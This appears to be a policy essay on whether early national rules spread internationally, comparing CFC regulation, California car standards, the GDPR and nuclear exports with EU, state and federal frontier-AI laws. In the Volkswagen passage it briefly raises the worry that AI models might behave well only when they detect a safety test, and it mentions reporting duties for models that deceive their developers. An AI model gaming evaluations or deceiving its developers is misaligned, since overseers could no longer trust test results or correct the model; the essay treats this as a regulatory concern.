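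Few governments followed the United States in banning CFCs in aerosols. Sweden scheduled a ban for 1979, Canada obtained voluntary cuts while it worked on rules, and the Netherlands required a label. The governments of the big European producers rejected the American approach, and companies such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for aerosols. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies made them near where they sold them. The American share would therefore have shrunk when Americans bought less, even if European companies took none of the American producers' customers. The fall in American use was temporary. Refrigeration, foam and solvents used more CFCs each year, and by 1985 total American use had passed its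 level before 1974.

So the American example did little for the first seven years. The better evidence for early regulation comes from DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, which had about a quarter of global capacity. In 1980 EPA proposed to extend its limits to other uses, and DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to resist. DuPont later said, in a 1986 position statement, that it had expected ozone to thin only gradually, leaving time to finish the research before regulating further. After the proposal, scientists lowered their estimates of the damage, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

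In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont's scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would seriously damage the ozone layer, and its managers came to think strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 the company announced that it would support an international limit. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says DuPont's announcement alone broke the industry's united opposition.

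DuPont also had a commercial reason. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe say DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times as much and few companies to be able to make them. But customers wouldn't pay that price while they could still buy CFCs. As a hypothetical example, a company that sells 100 tonnes of CFCs at a profit of $50 a tonne makes $5,000. If every government bans CFCs and the company sells 40 tonnes of a substitute at a profit of $1,000 a tonne, it makes $40,000. A limit in one country would create only that country's share of the new market.

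The threat of domestic law still mattered, because it affected which international rule DuPont would accept. Smith (1998) describes the company as lobbying for a quick treaty and then for deeper cuts. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more reluctant company, which wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition and accepted the treaty because it was milder than the American law it expected otherwise. DuPont also wanted assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's expectation that a company facing strict rules at home will try to bind its competitors too. But the ozone hole revived the domestic threat and the international negotiations at the same time, so nobody can say how far the threat would have influenced DuPont without the ozone hole.

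DuPont's change of position also made European producers suspect that it had secretly found a substitute, and they agreed only to limits that allowed some growth. The Chinese government might likewise read an American proposal to slow AI development as a sign that American companies expected to profit from the slowdown.

### The Montreal Protocol and its trade rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from 1989 and required a 50 percent cut by 1998. It also penalised countries that stayed outside. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later imports of products that contained CFCs. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export CFCs to non-members. According to Brack, a non-member that proved it was meeting the limits could avoid these restrictions.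 He adds that negotiators later disagreed about whether the restrictions were mainly meant to get countries to join or to stop factories from moving to countries that hadn't.

Sandler and Murdoch argued that self-interested countries would have made the cuts of the late 1980s even without the treaty, since national income and preferences explained most of the differences between countries. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, replied that much of their emissions data consisted of estimates used to fill gaps, and that the data overstated the cuts. When he repeated the analysis with figures that countries had reported to the United Nations, the neat relationship with income disappeared. His reply removes much of the evidence against the treaty having had an effect, but it doesn't show that the treaty caused the cuts.

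Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tests more directly whether the treaty caused innovation. She tracks how often patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 candidate substitutes for CFCs, and compares them with industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500 percent. A more conservative method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the other chemicals, gives 135 and 180 percent. Patents climbed over several years, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished substitutes until the treaty was signed, since that would have produced an immediate jump. Patenting also grew about as much for substitutes that never went into consumer appliances, so pressure from shoppers is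 an unlikely explanation.

Dugoua's data also suggest that the American ban of 1978 did little to encourage work on substitutes. Patents and articles on them stayed low and flat until 1987, because the ban covered a use for which pump sprays were good enough. She may understate the ban's effect, since Falkner reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and later built on that work. But the ban required only the easiest cuts and left the harder work of developing substitute chemicals to a later treaty that bound everyone.

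Later agreements were much stricter. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and rich countries promised money to help poor ones comply. In February 1992 President Bush announced that the United States would end production on its own by the end of 1995, and in November the other members accepted nearly the same date. This second American move had quicker results than the first, but by then the other governments had already committed to a full phaseout, companies had substitutes to sell, and everyone had seen the same alarming new measurements. Dugoua summarises Wagner (2016), *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, as arguing that the trade restrictions promoted full participation.

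Companies' investments also shaped what governments asked for, and a company that has paid to comply with one version of a rule has a reason to resist a better one. Falkner describes how ICI moved quickly into chlorine-free substitutes for CFCs, while DuPont also expanded production of substitutes that did some damage to ozone. European governments then pressed for an early end to the damaging substitutes, and the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, became the more cautious side.

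### California's car standards

California limited exhaust pollution from new cars starting with 1966 models. Congress authorised national standards in 1965, and the first, for 1968 models, closely resembled California's. *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) argues that car makers accepted federal regulation because other states had begun to consider their own limits, and one national rule was better for them than many state ones. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards but let California apply for a waiver. In 1977 it let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly.

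This arrangement made California's rule easy to copy. New York's legislature could choose California's rule or the federal one, so manufacturers never had to design cars to a third standard. More than a dozen states have chosen California's at various times. Together they make up a much larger market than California alone, which gives manufacturers more reason to build every car to the stricter standard. No equivalent of the American statute limits foreign governments to two choices.

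A later test is California's 2002 law limiting greenhouse gases from cars. In 2008 the federal government refused the waiver the state needed to enforce it. In 2009 the Obama administration granted the waiver and announced a national standard. California agreed to treat compliance with the national rule as compliance with its own, and manufacturers agreed to drop their lawsuits against the state law. That law clearly affected the bargain, since it gave the companies something to trade. But the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the federal agency could regulate these gases, the new president wanted to, and two of the largest manufacturers needed federal money to survive. Any of these might have produced a national standard without California's law.

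California has also set rules that it could not keep. In 1990 it required electric cars to make up 2 percent of large manufacturers' sales by 1998 and 10 percent by 2003. It dropped the early targets in 1996 because the batteries weren't good enough. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions that cancelled several of the state's federal waivers, including one for a rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued. An early state rule can therefore shape national law for decades and still depend on Congress's permission.

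Even tests on a finished car can miss a violation. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. American regulators had approved these cars since the 2009 model year and exposed the software only in 2015, after independent researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Dickens worries about the same problem with AI models that behave well when they detect a safety test, although a model might do this without its developer planning it.

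### The GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It requires a legal basis for using personal data, gives people the right to see what a company holds about them and often to have it deleted, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. It covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so an American company that does this must comply even if all its computers are in the United States.

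Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, says that the GDPR inspired California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's data protection law, and that Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide. Microsoft also promised the GDPR's main rights to customers everywhere. Facebook instead changed the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe shortly before the GDPR took effect, so that it would not cover them. Those users had until then dealt with Facebook's Irish subsidiary. Rewriting a contract costs far less than building a second product, and Facebook's business depended on personal data more than Microsoft's did.

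The history of data privacy laws is good evidence that European ideas spread over several decades, but weaker evidence that one strict law persuades other countries to follow it within a few years. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 120 countries with data privacy laws in early 2017 and 162 in early 2023, so most of those countries had a law before the GDPR applied. Many had drawn on an EU directive of 1995 or a European convention of 1981, and the first national law was Sweden's in 1973. Trading partners such as Japan also had a reason to tighten their laws whether or not they admired the EU's, because doing so could make data transfers easier.

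*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the regulation drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of the apps that left may have misused data, but the fall in new arrivals is harder to count as a benefit. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the regulation took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. The regulation was intended partly to restrain large technology companies, but it helped the largest of them, at least at first.

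Enforcement of the GDPR was slower than the law's reputation suggested. Ireland's regulator supervises many of the American companies because their European headquarters are there, and other European regulators often complained that it was slow. Its largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, came in May 2023, five years after the regulation took effect. Even a country that quickly copies such a law has to build its own regulator to enforce it.

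### Nuclear exports

A nuclear reactor can produce both electricity and plutonium for bombs. From the 1950s, the United States sold reactors and fuel to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of all their nuclear material, and in return promised them access to civilian technology. The five countries that had already tested weapons could keep them under the treaty but had to promise to negotiate disarmament.

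In 1974 India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that stopped American exports of reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. Other suppliers kept looser conditions. When the law blocked American fuel for India's Tarapur power station, France agreed to supply it instead. The main supplier countries made full inspections a common condition only in 1992, 14 years after the American law, when inspectors' discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq persuaded them to.

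President Carter's decision in 1977 to defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely is a closer parallel to pausing AI at home. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used nuclear fuel so that reactors can burn it again. Carter hoped that other countries would follow, but France, Britain and Japan continued. They had invested heavily, wanted to depend less on imported energy after the oil crisis, and faced little penalty for refusing. The United States had more success with direct pressure on South Korea, which gave up a planned French reprocessing plant when threatened with losing the support it depended on as an ally.

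Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that states that relied on the United States largely stopped starting nuclear weapons programmes after American laws of the late 1970s threatened to cut off countries that sought the weapons. Sanctions look ineffective if one counts only the cases in which the United States imposed them, because the governments that ignored the threat had the least to lose. But civilian and military uses remained hard to separate. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, finds that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes. Some may have asked for the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the help itself may explain only part of the difference.

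### The conditions that recur

Early rules spread best where the regulator controlled something others wanted, where compliance didn't mean giving up the product's benefits, and where governments could find violations and punish outsiders. No case fully met all of these conditions.

| Condition | CFCs | Car exhaust | Personal data | Nuclear exports | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something others want | Access to members' markets | Access to California and the states that copy it | European customers and data | Reactors, fuel and American support | Customers, advanced chips and cloud computing |
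| A substitute | Pump sprays, then new chemicals | Cleaner engines, but not electric cars in the 1990s | The same services with less data | Other energy, or imported fuel | Safer or weaker models, but perhaps nothing equally capable |
| Visible violations | A few large producers, with reported output | Testable cars, though Volkswagen cheated for years | Often hidden inside companies | Measurable material, though inspectors missed secret plants | Large computing sites, but not what runs on them |
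| A penalty for outsiders | Trade bans | No sales in those states | Fines and limits on data transfers | Lost supplies and aid | No general trade penalty in the laws now in force |

Frontier AI meets the first condition for companies that sell abroad and for countries that depend on American chips. Like the CFC industry, it has only a few leading producers. But DuPont supported a ban when CFCs had become a poor business and it expected to make more from their replacements, whereas frontier AI developers depend on their models for their value. A company that was ahead in safety might still profit from a strict rule, and Maxwell and Briscoe advise regulators to look for such companies. Crum adds that AI companies may want regulation because it makes customers trust their products, which was less true of internet platforms. He also doubts that AI will stay as concentrated as the internet industry.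 A rule that suits three leaders would be harder to keep if cheap copies brought in dozens of others.

A group of governments could create the missing penalty by selling advanced chips and cloud computing only to members that limited their own developers, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. That would put pressure on countries that needed the chips, but less on China if it could make enough of its own. Smuggling would also be easier than it was with CFCs, because a thief can send a model's weights abroad in a file, while a CFC producer had to ship a new tank for every sale.

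The comparison with AI is weakest on how much time regulators have to correct a violation. If a country secretly made CFCs at 1 percent of the world's former rate and inspectors took two years to find the factory, the extra emissions would equal 2 percent of what the world once released in a year. Members could then close the factory, and the ozone layer would slowly recover. The smog-forming gases in car exhaust clear within days, and although its carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, one manufacturer's violation adds only a little. A regulator can order a company to delete data years after the company collected it. But if a training run produced a model nobody could control, there might be no time to correct the mistake. DuPont's argument for waiting until the research was finished was risky even though CFCs did their harm gradually, and it would be far riskier if the harm were sudden.

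Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI, because a single violation can be disastrous. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today. Compared with what he feared, export conditions and inspections look like a partial success, though alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back. Someone who believes that one uncontrolled AI developer would probably cause human extinction couldn't accept even one exception.

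Governments have sometimes acted before the science was settled. When they signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole, and the decisive measurements came later. The hole was frightening but survivable, and it was enough to prompt an agreement because officials had spent a decade studying ozone depletion and the largest producer of CFCs had decided it could accept a limit. An AI incident or an alarming test result might have the same effect, if it came before the first irreversible mistake.

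## Whether AI rules have spread and lasted so far

The European Union adopted the AI Act in spring 2024, three years after it published the draft that Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam have since passed AI laws, and Brazil's Senate has approved a bill. American states have passed laws on frontier models that resemble one another far more than they resemble the EU's. But the EU has also postponed part of its Act, Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and a bill in Utah failed after the White House opposed it.

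### What other governments took from the EU

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. During the negotiations, the EU added duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for existential risk. These duties are a separate part of the Act, so a country can copy either part without the other.

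| Country | Law or bill | What resembles the AI Act | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses, labels on AI-generated content, safety duties above a compute threshold | No banned uses, a higher threshold, very small fines |
| Japan | AI promotion law, passed in May 2025 | Little beyond its general aims | No risk categories and no fines |
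| Brazil | Bill 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024 | Banned uses and strict duties for high-risk ones | Wider rights for individuals, payment for copyrighted training material |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Categories of risk with different duties | A state fund for AI development |
| China | Separate rules for different kinds of AI, from 2022 | Labels on AI-generated content | Registration of algorithms, political control of content |

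South Korea came closest to copying both parts, but its law gives companies much less reason to comply. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a developer with worldwide revenue of $1 billion could pay up to $30 million, 1,500 times as much. South Korea also used the American compute threshold of 10^26 operations instead of the EU's 10^25.

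Japan's law mainly promotes AI research and use. Officials can investigate harmful cases and offer guidance, but they can't fine anyone. Japan had more influence on frontier developers in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies and led talks on a voluntary code of conduct. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites a former adviser to President Biden who said the code drew heavily on promises American companies had already made to the White House.

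China wrote its first AI rules before the EU had finished the AI Act. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and those on generative AI in August 2023. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, count China and the United States among the few countries with enough expertise to design their own AI regulation. They also point out that China's rules on recommendation algorithms are stricter than the AI Act, which mostly requires disclosure for systems not on its high-risk list. They add that Brazil's bill gives people affected by AI rights that the Act doesn't.

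Crum expected something like this mixture under what he calls experimentalist governance, in which governments that face the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch the results and copy selectively. The theory fits the five countries well, but it would fit almost any outcome short of complete imitation. South Korea, Brazil and Vietnam all sort uses of AI by risk, as the EU had proposed in 2021, and it seems unlikely that all three would have done so without its example. The EU had much less influence on rules for the most capable models. Of the five countries, only South Korea adopted a compute threshold for safety duties.

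### How copying can spread a weakness

Almada and Radu think the AI Act may well become a global standard, and that this could be bad for the rights it is supposed to protect. The EU can legislate only where its member countries have given it power. They have given it a general power to regulate the common market but no general power to protect fundamental rights, so the drafters wrote the AI Act as a product-safety law. Such laws define risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity.

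That definition works for a machine that might injure its operator, but less well when nobody can agree how to measure the harm, or when many small wrongs add up to serious harm. For instance, one bank's software might slightly underrate an applicant, who could still borrow elsewhere. If every bank used the same software, the applicant might get no loan. Almada and Radu add that companies usually check their own compliance, and that private standards bodies decide much of what the Act's abstract requirements mean in practice.

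A country that copied the Act would also copy these limits, even if its own constitution allowed it to protect rights directly. Almada and Radu feared that the EU was steering a Council of Europe treaty on AI in the same direction, even though the treaty could have filled the gaps. Other governments also pushed the treaty towards lighter rules. Kraus notes that the United States, one of the first to sign, had sought exemptions for private companies.

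The same thing could happen with rules on catastrophic risk. California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a poor measure of danger. A developer that built a dangerous model with less compute would escape the duties that threshold triggers in all three places. If each had chosen a different test, the developer would be more likely to meet at least one. The EU has partly avoided this problem by letting its AI Office designate smaller models as dangerous.

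### What companies changed outside Europe

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSIS reports that the code requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The EU's first list of signatories, from August 2025, named 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

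The signatures suggest that most leading Western developers want to stay in the European market. A de facto Brussels Effect would also require the code to change how they behave outside Europe. That is plausible because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so testing the model for safety and protecting its weights benefit customers everywhere. But the leading developers had already promised much of what the code contains. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and companies promised to follow such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford University study that found the code's safety measures closely matched the companies' existing frameworks.

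This makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf cites Anthropic as a company that voluntarily applies EU standards worldwide, but Anthropic published its first framework almost two years before the code appeared. Better evidence of a Brussels Effect would be a safety measure that several companies adopted only after the code appeared and then applied to models they sold outside Europe.

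The code could still matter by making existing measures harder to abandon. A company can withdraw a voluntary framework when a rival gets ahead, but under the Act it risks a fine if it stops managing the dangers of its models. There is little evidence of this so far, because the European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026.

Companies also promise more than they do. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. In another assessment, which graded companies on the promises they made in Seoul, Anthropic received a B-minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. Campaigners chose the grading criteria, but the results suggest that companies with similar documents can do very different amounts of work.

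### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

American states first tried a strict law, California's SB 1047, which would have covered expensive models trained with more than 10^26 operations and some modified versions of them. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. CSIS says even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law confined to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

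Newsom then commissioned a report on frontier AI, which recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill from the same state senator. It kept the compute threshold he had objected to. New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act have since built on SB 53.

| Law or bill | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Outside assessment | Harm that counts as catastrophic | Power to stop a model |
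|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | Required | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Developer must be able to shut it down |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Optional | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Optional | Same as SB 53 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 15 days | Required | Same as SB 53 | None |
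| FRONTIER Act (pending) | 72 hours | Required | Same as SB 53 | Secretary of Commerce can suspend its development |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Required, with exceptions | No minimum number of casualties, and includes damage to infrastructure and rights | Commission can restrict or withdraw it in the EU |

Some of these similarities could have arisen without copying, since any legislature that worried about dangerous models might require developers to test them and report accidents. Matching arbitrary details are better evidence of copying. California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors all chose a casualty threshold of 50. If each had chosen independently and been equally likely to pick 10, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000, the chance of all four picking the same number would be 1 in 125. New York's bill originally set the threshold at 100, and CSIS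 reports that California was the first to lower the number.

The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also suggests that AI rules have spread. The act sets the same unusual conditions as New York's law for reporting a model that deceives its developer. It also follows New York's law in its register of developers and its quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use.

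The EU's influence on these laws is less clear. CSIS doubts that a Brussels Effect explains the similarities, and instead describes "coevolution" among governments, companies and researchers. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the group that wrote the part of the EU's code on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University worked on both the code and Newsom's report. Many of the same companies and campaign groups lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic. The EU and the American states may therefore have drawn on the same ideas without one copying the other.

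The compute threshold is a better example of an early domestic rule that shaped later ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. CSIS says most of the state bills took their threshold from the order, which also gave the EU's negotiators a point of comparison. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws and South Korea's rules still use the number. An early rule can evidently influence others even if it doesn't last, though this one spread a definition rather than a limit on what companies may build.

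### Where the federal bill goes further

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill adds two tests based on spending, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. A "large" developer has trained a model above the compute threshold, spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. For a "very large" developer, the spending threshold is $10 billion and the earnings threshold is $5 billion.

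The four enacted laws mostly let developers decide what counts as too much risk. Under the federal bill, a new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its framework. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were good enough. These reports might reveal that a developer is following a bad framework, which the yearly audit can't do because it only covers compliance.

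Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who expected AI to cure many diseases might approve a model with a noticeable chance of causing disaster, while one who gave more weight to future generations would reject it. The bill also lets the new official raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models that fell below the thresholds, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

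### Where governments have retreated

The clearest European retreat is the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties will now start 16 months late, in December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will start a year late, in August 2028. The Commission said companies needed more time because the technical standards weren't ready. Crum adds that the Trump administration, European companies and some European politicians had pressed the Commission to slow down.

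The Omnibus delayed the most expensive part of the EU's law, but it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied for almost a year and are the part most relevant to existential risk. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, starting in December 2026.

Colorado gave up more of its AI rules. In 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed its start until June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the replacement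 removed many important safety and testing requirements. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed, since Polis had already backed a federal ban on most state AI laws in 2025.

Utah's HB 286 resembled California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill had the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and would also have required plans to protect children from chatbots. It passed a House committee without opposition. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the Senate. The Republican who wrote the bill, Doug Fiefia, still beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

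The letter was part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a group solely to challenge these laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Connecticut passed a broad AI law the same year, despite the industry's request for a veto. The White House may have had most influence in Utah because its party controlled the legislature, though one case can't establish that.

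Kraus describes a similar retreat in international politics during 2025. That year's G7 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", and the EU withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI. He blames the Trump administration for much of this but points out that France changed its position earlier. France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Between those two moves, investors had put €105 million into Mistral, a new French developer. One of Mistral's founders, a former government minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. France had more to lose from strict rules once it had a frontier company. Other governments that hope to have one may reason the same way.

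Governments can change direction again when the danger becomes more visible. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS says this prompted the White House to consider reviewing powerful models before release, although the order it issued in June made the reviews voluntary. Public opinion had not followed the politicians' retreat from regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

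The rules for frontier developers have so far lasted better than the broader rules on uses of AI. The frontier rules cover a few rich companies that already did much of what is required, while Colorado's original law would have affected ordinary employers and banks. A rule that forced frontier developers to delay their models would cost them far more, giving them a much stronger reason to fight it.

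### The dispute over preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can state which laws it overrides, and courts can sometimes infer a conflict when it doesn't. A president can't override a state law by order alone, so Executive Order 14365 relies on lawsuits and money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would displace parts of a law like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this.

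Supporters of preemption want companies to face one set of rules. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes Trump's demand for a single standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions. The group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few concerned frontier developers, so replacing only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would probably be worth much less.

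Obernolte and Trahan began with a broad proposal. Their draft Great American AI Act, published in June 2026, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected the draft to bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, while letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI safety, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year block. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws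 would make it harmful overall.

The sponsors responded with a narrower clause. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. But the summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

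On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that would turn this limit into a floor. For example, the federal bill gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, California gives them 15 days, and another state might require reports within 24 hours. A federal ceiling would replace both state deadlines with 72 hours, while a floor would replace only California's and leave the 24-hour deadline in place.

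Deciding which law is more protective will often be harder. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours but no audits, while the federal law required audits but allowed 72 hours for reports. A court that compared the laws clause by clause would keep the state's deadline, but one that compared them as a whole might reject the state law as weaker. Trahan has not yet released the full text, so it is unclear who would decide and how.

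The choice between a floor and a ceiling would affect the incentive to regulate early. A ceiling would stop California from trying a stricter rule that other states could copy, at least in the three areas the bill covers, while a floor would still allow it. But a floor would give companies less in return for accepting federal audits, since they might still face different rules in different states. Letting states choose only between California's standard and the federal one, as was done for car exhaust, would reduce that problem.

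*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass a bill before its new members take office in January, the bill has to be introduced again. Democrats will then control the House, which may improve the chances of a floor.

### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

Suppose that a weak law lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a strong law would lower it by another 5 points. If the weak law makes the strong one more likely to pass, its total benefit is more than 0.1 points. But if it reduces the strong law's chance of passing by more than 2 percentage points, it does more harm than good, because 2 percent of 5 points is 0.1 points. A small change in a later law's chance of passing can therefore matter more than the first law's direct effect.

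Psychologists have studied a similar question in individuals. In a 1966 experiment, researchers asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawns. Only 17 percent of those asked outright agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, Beaman, Cole and colleagues (1983) combined the results of many later experiments on this "foot-in-the-door" effect and found that it was usually weak and sometimes went the other way. Legislatures also differ from homeowners because their members change, lobbyists work on them between votes, and a legislator may support a small measure to avoid a larger one.

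Experiments on climate policy are a little closer to the question about AI. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose to enrol households in green electricity by default. The default seemed to give them false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Their support for the tax recovered when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Supporters of a weak AI law might therefore do less harm to the chances of a strong one if they admitted how little the weak law would do.

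Studies of real policies suggest how a weak rule can lead to a strong one. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* that early climate policies in Germany and California made later ones easier by lowering costs, creating businesses that gained from stricter rules and building the necessary institutions. German solar subsidies, for instance, helped make panels cheaper and created an industry that wanted more support.

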